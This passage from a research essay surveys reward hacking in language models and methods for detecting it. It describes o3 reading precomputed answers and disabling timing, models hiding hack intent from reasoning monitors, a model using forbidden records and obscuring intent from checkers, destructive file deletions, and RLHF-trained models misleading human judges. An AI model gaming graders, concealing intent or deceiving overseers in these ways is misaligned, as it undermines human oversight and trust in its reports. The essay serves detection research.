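Some of the clearest cases are in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's model o3 on software and AI research tasks. One task was to write fast code for a graphics processor. A scoring program would time the code and compare its output with a known correct answer. o3's code searched through the running functions, found the answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled a step that the scoring program needed for accurate timing, so the code seemed to run almost infinitely fast. In another case, o3 redefined the "equals" operation so that every comparison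 with the correct answer came out true.

Here, o3 had almost certainly computed the facts it exploited. Code that searches for the stored answer has to refer to it somehow, and this code included a comment that the program would simply return the stored answer if it was visible. Plans written as code often name what they exploit, which makes step 6 of the argument easy to confirm for these plans. The result may not carry over to plans in other forms. The four hundred commands in the vault, for example, don't mention a lens or a photograph.

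METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because o3 could read the entire scoring function in those tasks. On one of them, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics processor task adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably judged that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR concludes that recent models often understand that they are cheating, unlike older game-playing agents, which did not know what their designers intended. That seems right about the ten answers, but o3 could already see its finished plan when it gave them. Another of METR's experiments suggests that knowing the user's wishes had little effect on whether o3 chose to hack. On one task, METR added instructions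 not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, and o3 still planned to hack in most of its 20 attempts with each prompt.

Sometimes o3 was wrong about the exploit itself. In many runs of a task based on programming contests, it assumed the answers were available and wrote code to read them, but there were none. The algorithm behind Thompson's chip could not have made this mistake, because it kept only what had already worked. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour. An observer who saw only the attempt couldn't tell whether o3 had a false belief about this task or a habit that had worked in earlier ones.

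### When the reasoning leaves out the exploit

METR built a classifier to look for reward hacking in written reasoning as well, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. METR then read the highest-scoring examples. The reasoning in them was about hacking and closely matched o3's visible output.

Training may remove this openness. In a 2025 study at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues had one model monitor another's reasoning for reward hacking. As *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the result, agents under too much optimisation pressure kept hacking but hid their intent. So if developers have penalised a model for incriminating reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning is poor evidence of its intent.

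Models also leave things out of their reasoning without any such pressure. In a 2025 Anthropic study covered by the same summary, Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hints. The models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases, and their reasoning did not mention reward hacks even though nobody had trained them against a monitor. But METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. Models are therefore most likely to leave out an exploit when it is simple enough to use without written reasoning.

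Wang, Joshi and colleagues (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, 2025) studied silent exploits by training models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one set of maths problems, the prompt included the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. In another, the program that marked the answers also accepted any negative number. To decide which responses were hacks, they used something close to the removal test. They gave the model a wrong ID, or re-marked its answer with the loophole closed, and counted the response as a hack if it now failed.

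The reasoning in these responses can look plausible. One problem asks how many ways seven books can be arranged, and the answer is 48. A model with the leaked answer multiplied 2! × 2! × 3! × 4, which is 96, but wrote that the result was 48. A model that had learned the other loophole calculated a total of 115,200 and then put a minus sign in front of it.

Wang and colleagues detected these hacks by cutting the reasoning off at various points and making the model answer immediately. A model that isn't hacking usually needs most of its reasoning to get the reward, whereas a model with a leaked answer can often get it near the start. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct; a perfect detector scores 1. In one maths test, their method scored close to 1, while a language model that read the full reasoning levelled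 off at about 0.7. With leaked solutions to coding problems, their method scored 0.6 and the language model scored less than 0.1, because the hacking model had made up plausible reasoning to fit the solution. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies similar behaviour in code repair, where the program contains only a table of answers to the visible tests but the reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug.

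The two maths loopholes differ in what the model must have computed. To use the leaked answer, it must find the number in the problem ID and carry it through to the end. The other loophole is that the marking program accepts negative numbers, which nothing in the question indicates. Training rewarded the minus sign, and the model may have kept adding it out of habit, like the network that won at five-in-a-row by playing a very distant square. When Wang and colleagues forced the model to answer early, its answers were also consistently negative. That fits a habit, though it doesn't rule out some internal record of how the marking works.

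### Probes that detect shortcuts

A network's activity might reveal an exploit that its reasoning doesn't mention. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activity of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, while it wrote code. With a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs, so for the main experiments they used prompts that allowed cheating. One told the model to make the tests report success "by any means necessary". Another language model labelled each run by whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or a hard-coded output.

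The researchers labelled failed shortcuts as shortcuts too. An agent that deletes one failing test has done the same thing whether or not another test then fails, so a probe for what the agent computed should respond in both cases. Their best monitor combined the probes with simple features of the finished files. Given a shortcut and an honest attempt at the same problem, it ranked the shortcut higher about 99.7% of the time.

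This is an impressive detector, but it doesn't show that the model represented the weakness it was exploiting. The probes read the model's activity as it writes the code, so they can respond to the text of the shortcut itself. When the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of its shortcuts did so. A probe could detect nearly all the shortcuts in that setting by detecting test edits, without picking up anything about why an edit would fool the grader.

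The labels are even less specific in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026). The researchers trained one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell the two apart from their internal activity. They tested the classifier on versions trained on mixtures of both kinds of data. Measured against another language model's judgments of the answers, its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.95. But the classifier could have learned any general difference between the two original versions. Its signal was strongest early in the reasoning for a Llama model and near the end for a Qwen model, so it is hard to say that the signal marks the moment when a model notices an exploit.

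### Following one exploit at a time

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners, contains more specific evidence. Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to separate the network's activity into many features, and interpreted each feature from the texts that activate it most. They also used a second model to describe internal states in words. They warn that this model may invent details, but they trust it more when the same concept recurs.

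In one episode, a user had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, but once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. The model submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error around it, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight."

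This is close to what step 6 describes. The features appeared when the model gained the information, and its later choices show that it used the information. However, the evidence is a single transcript from an early version of the model, and the written reasoning had already revealed much of this.

In another episode, the model was told to do a task without macros. It used them anyway and defined a variable called No_macro_used, set to True, that did nothing. Its written reasoning was less revealing this time and didn't mention a grader. The second model's output described the internal state partly as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". If that is accurate, the model had computed something about how a checker might work. But it had only guessed that there was a checker, and Anthropic did not test whether the thought of a grader affected what the model did.

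Anthropic did run such a test on a case where the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model didn't consider searching memory and tried ordinary methods instead. When they amplified it, the model also searched less, but because it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative association with it.

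The experiment shows that the feature affects the model's choice, which a probe could not have shown. Strengthening the feature led to refusals, though someone who found it active might have expected more hacking, so a simple reading of such features can mislead. The feature represents risky code in general, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model represented the particular weakness it tried to exploit.

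In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tracked the model's awareness of graders during training. This awareness increased in coding environments where the model was at high risk of exploiting its grader. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than a tool that described the model's internal states. Suppressing the awareness lowered the model's reward and reduced certain habits of presentation, such as announcing that it had followed instructions. The content of the solutions changed little, although the researchers didn't measure this precisely.

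Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that this model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Wrong answers that look right

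A model can mislead people without computing that it does so. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs and was rewarded in training for passing the two easiest tests of each program.

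They then paid people to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training raised people's approval of the programs by 14 percentage points but hardly made the programs more correct. The share of incorrect programs that people accepted rose from 30% to 48%. When the training used a reward model built for the task, the share of incorrect answers about the stories that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Some of the incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

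Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what tests people would write, but training could produce the same result without that prediction. If training rewards only success on easy inputs, it will favour programs that handle easy inputs, which are the ones people tend to try. As with the robot hand, the model could be exploiting a weakness in its judges that shaped its training but that the model itself never computed.

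They also tried a kind of probe that had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted backdoor that makes it write flawed code. On their own model it did little better than guessing, even after they replaced it with a more flexible classifier and tried many settings.

The probe may have failed because the model represented its errors in a form the probe didn't detect, or because the model didn't represent them at all. A sleeper agent has to detect its trigger before it can misbehave, which gives a probe something to find. A model that writes a program as well as it can but gets the hard cases wrong might have no comparable state for a probe to find.

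The training was also flawed. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no story at all, so they could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the story experiments with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again in this new setup, accuracy stayed close to chance, though training no longer made it worse.

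This makes the original result weaker evidence about ordinary training, but it illustrates well how a model can be persuasive without knowing the truth. If the passage that settles a question is missing, the model can't work out from the story that its answer is wrong. A perfectly honest reporter could say at most that the model had no basis for its answer. That report would still be useful, since some of the arguments contained invented evidence.

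Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the probe test, and made only small checks on the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Later probes have been much better at detecting shortcuts in code. But Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on labelled shortcuts from a model whose prompt permitted them, so their results don't show whether a probe could find errors that a model had learned to make convincing without such a prompt.

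### Plans inside game-playing networks

A model-free agent has no predictor, so the argument from success to knowledge doesn't directly apply to it. It may still learn to plan, and the best evidence of this comes from research on games.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Several groups have studied a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies parts of the network that represent its tendency to move in each direction, both soon and much later. The network also solves 4.7% more puzzles if researchers show it the opening position ten times before it moves, which gives it more time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the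 network's plans improve with this extra computation.

Causal evidence also comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes probes that read planned movements from the internal state of this kind of agent. Researchers then changed that state along the directions the probes had found, in levels built for the purpose. This steered the agent's behaviour more often than the same procedure with random probes did.

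A similar result holds for chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the neural network in the engine Leela Chess Zero that takes a position and outputs a move. In positions where the network had found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activity on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies considerably with the position.

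These networks are evidence against treating every learned policy as a set of habits. A policy that raises a photograph at the sound of breaking glass might have worked out the next several steps, even if its developers never gave it a predictor. But a network that looks ahead doesn't always act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess puzzles where the correct move keeps only a small probability in Leela's final output, and finds that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

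The chess and Sokoban experiments have mostly found representations of planned moves, not of the reasons those moves work. A probe may detect a bishop move planned for two turns ahead without showing whether the network also represents that the opposing knight is pinned and can't recapture. Similarly, in the vault example, a state that stands for "raise the arm after the burglar leaves" would be part of a plan, but it wouldn't contain the fact that the arm will block the lens.

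### Harms that nobody has labelled

To test the vault case, researchers need a task in which every measurement looks right but they know the outcome is wrong. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) was an early attempt to build such tests, and its suggestions for future work included training a policy and measuring success more directly. Wang and colleagues have since trained policies that learn to use loopholes, and METR has recorded models finding loopholes that nobody planted. But most of these exploits, such as an edited test, a copied answer or a redefined "equals", are easy to name. Someone must recognise an exploit before they can train a probe on it or check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

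Researchers have studied incidental harms much less, since a score that ignores these harms gives them nothing to measure. Some of the closest evidence comes from Anthropic's work on destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or posting private credentials publicly. The researchers cut transcripts off just before such an action and had the model continue from there many times. The model was less likely to take the action when it deliberated first, apparently because deliberating made the risks more salient. This fits a model that can work out a harm but often doesn't, although it may instead have represented the harm all along and given it little weight.

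A more direct experiment could use pairs of coding tasks with the same visible tests. In one task of each pair, the obvious fix would also break a feature that no test covers. Researchers could check whether a probe of the model's internal activity can distinguish the harmful fix from the harmless one before anyone asks about that feature. They would need to test the probe on unfamiliar programs and compare it with a classifier that sees only the code, because the harm may be easy to derive from the files even if the model never derived it.

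An opaque predictor would be even harder to test than the coding agents, which wrote their exploits in a language people can read. None of these experiments used a predictor known to get its results the way the Fermat test does. The early-answer method comes closest to detecting an exploit that nobody can name. It needs no labelled hacks, and Wang and colleagues used it to rediscover the loopholes they had planted by grouping responses that earned their reward suspiciously early. Like mechanistic anomaly detection, it looks for success achieved in an unusual way. But it relies on the exploit being easier than the task. A plan that needs four hundred commands to fake a diamond might take as much reasoning as a plan to protect one, and then the method wouldn't detect it.
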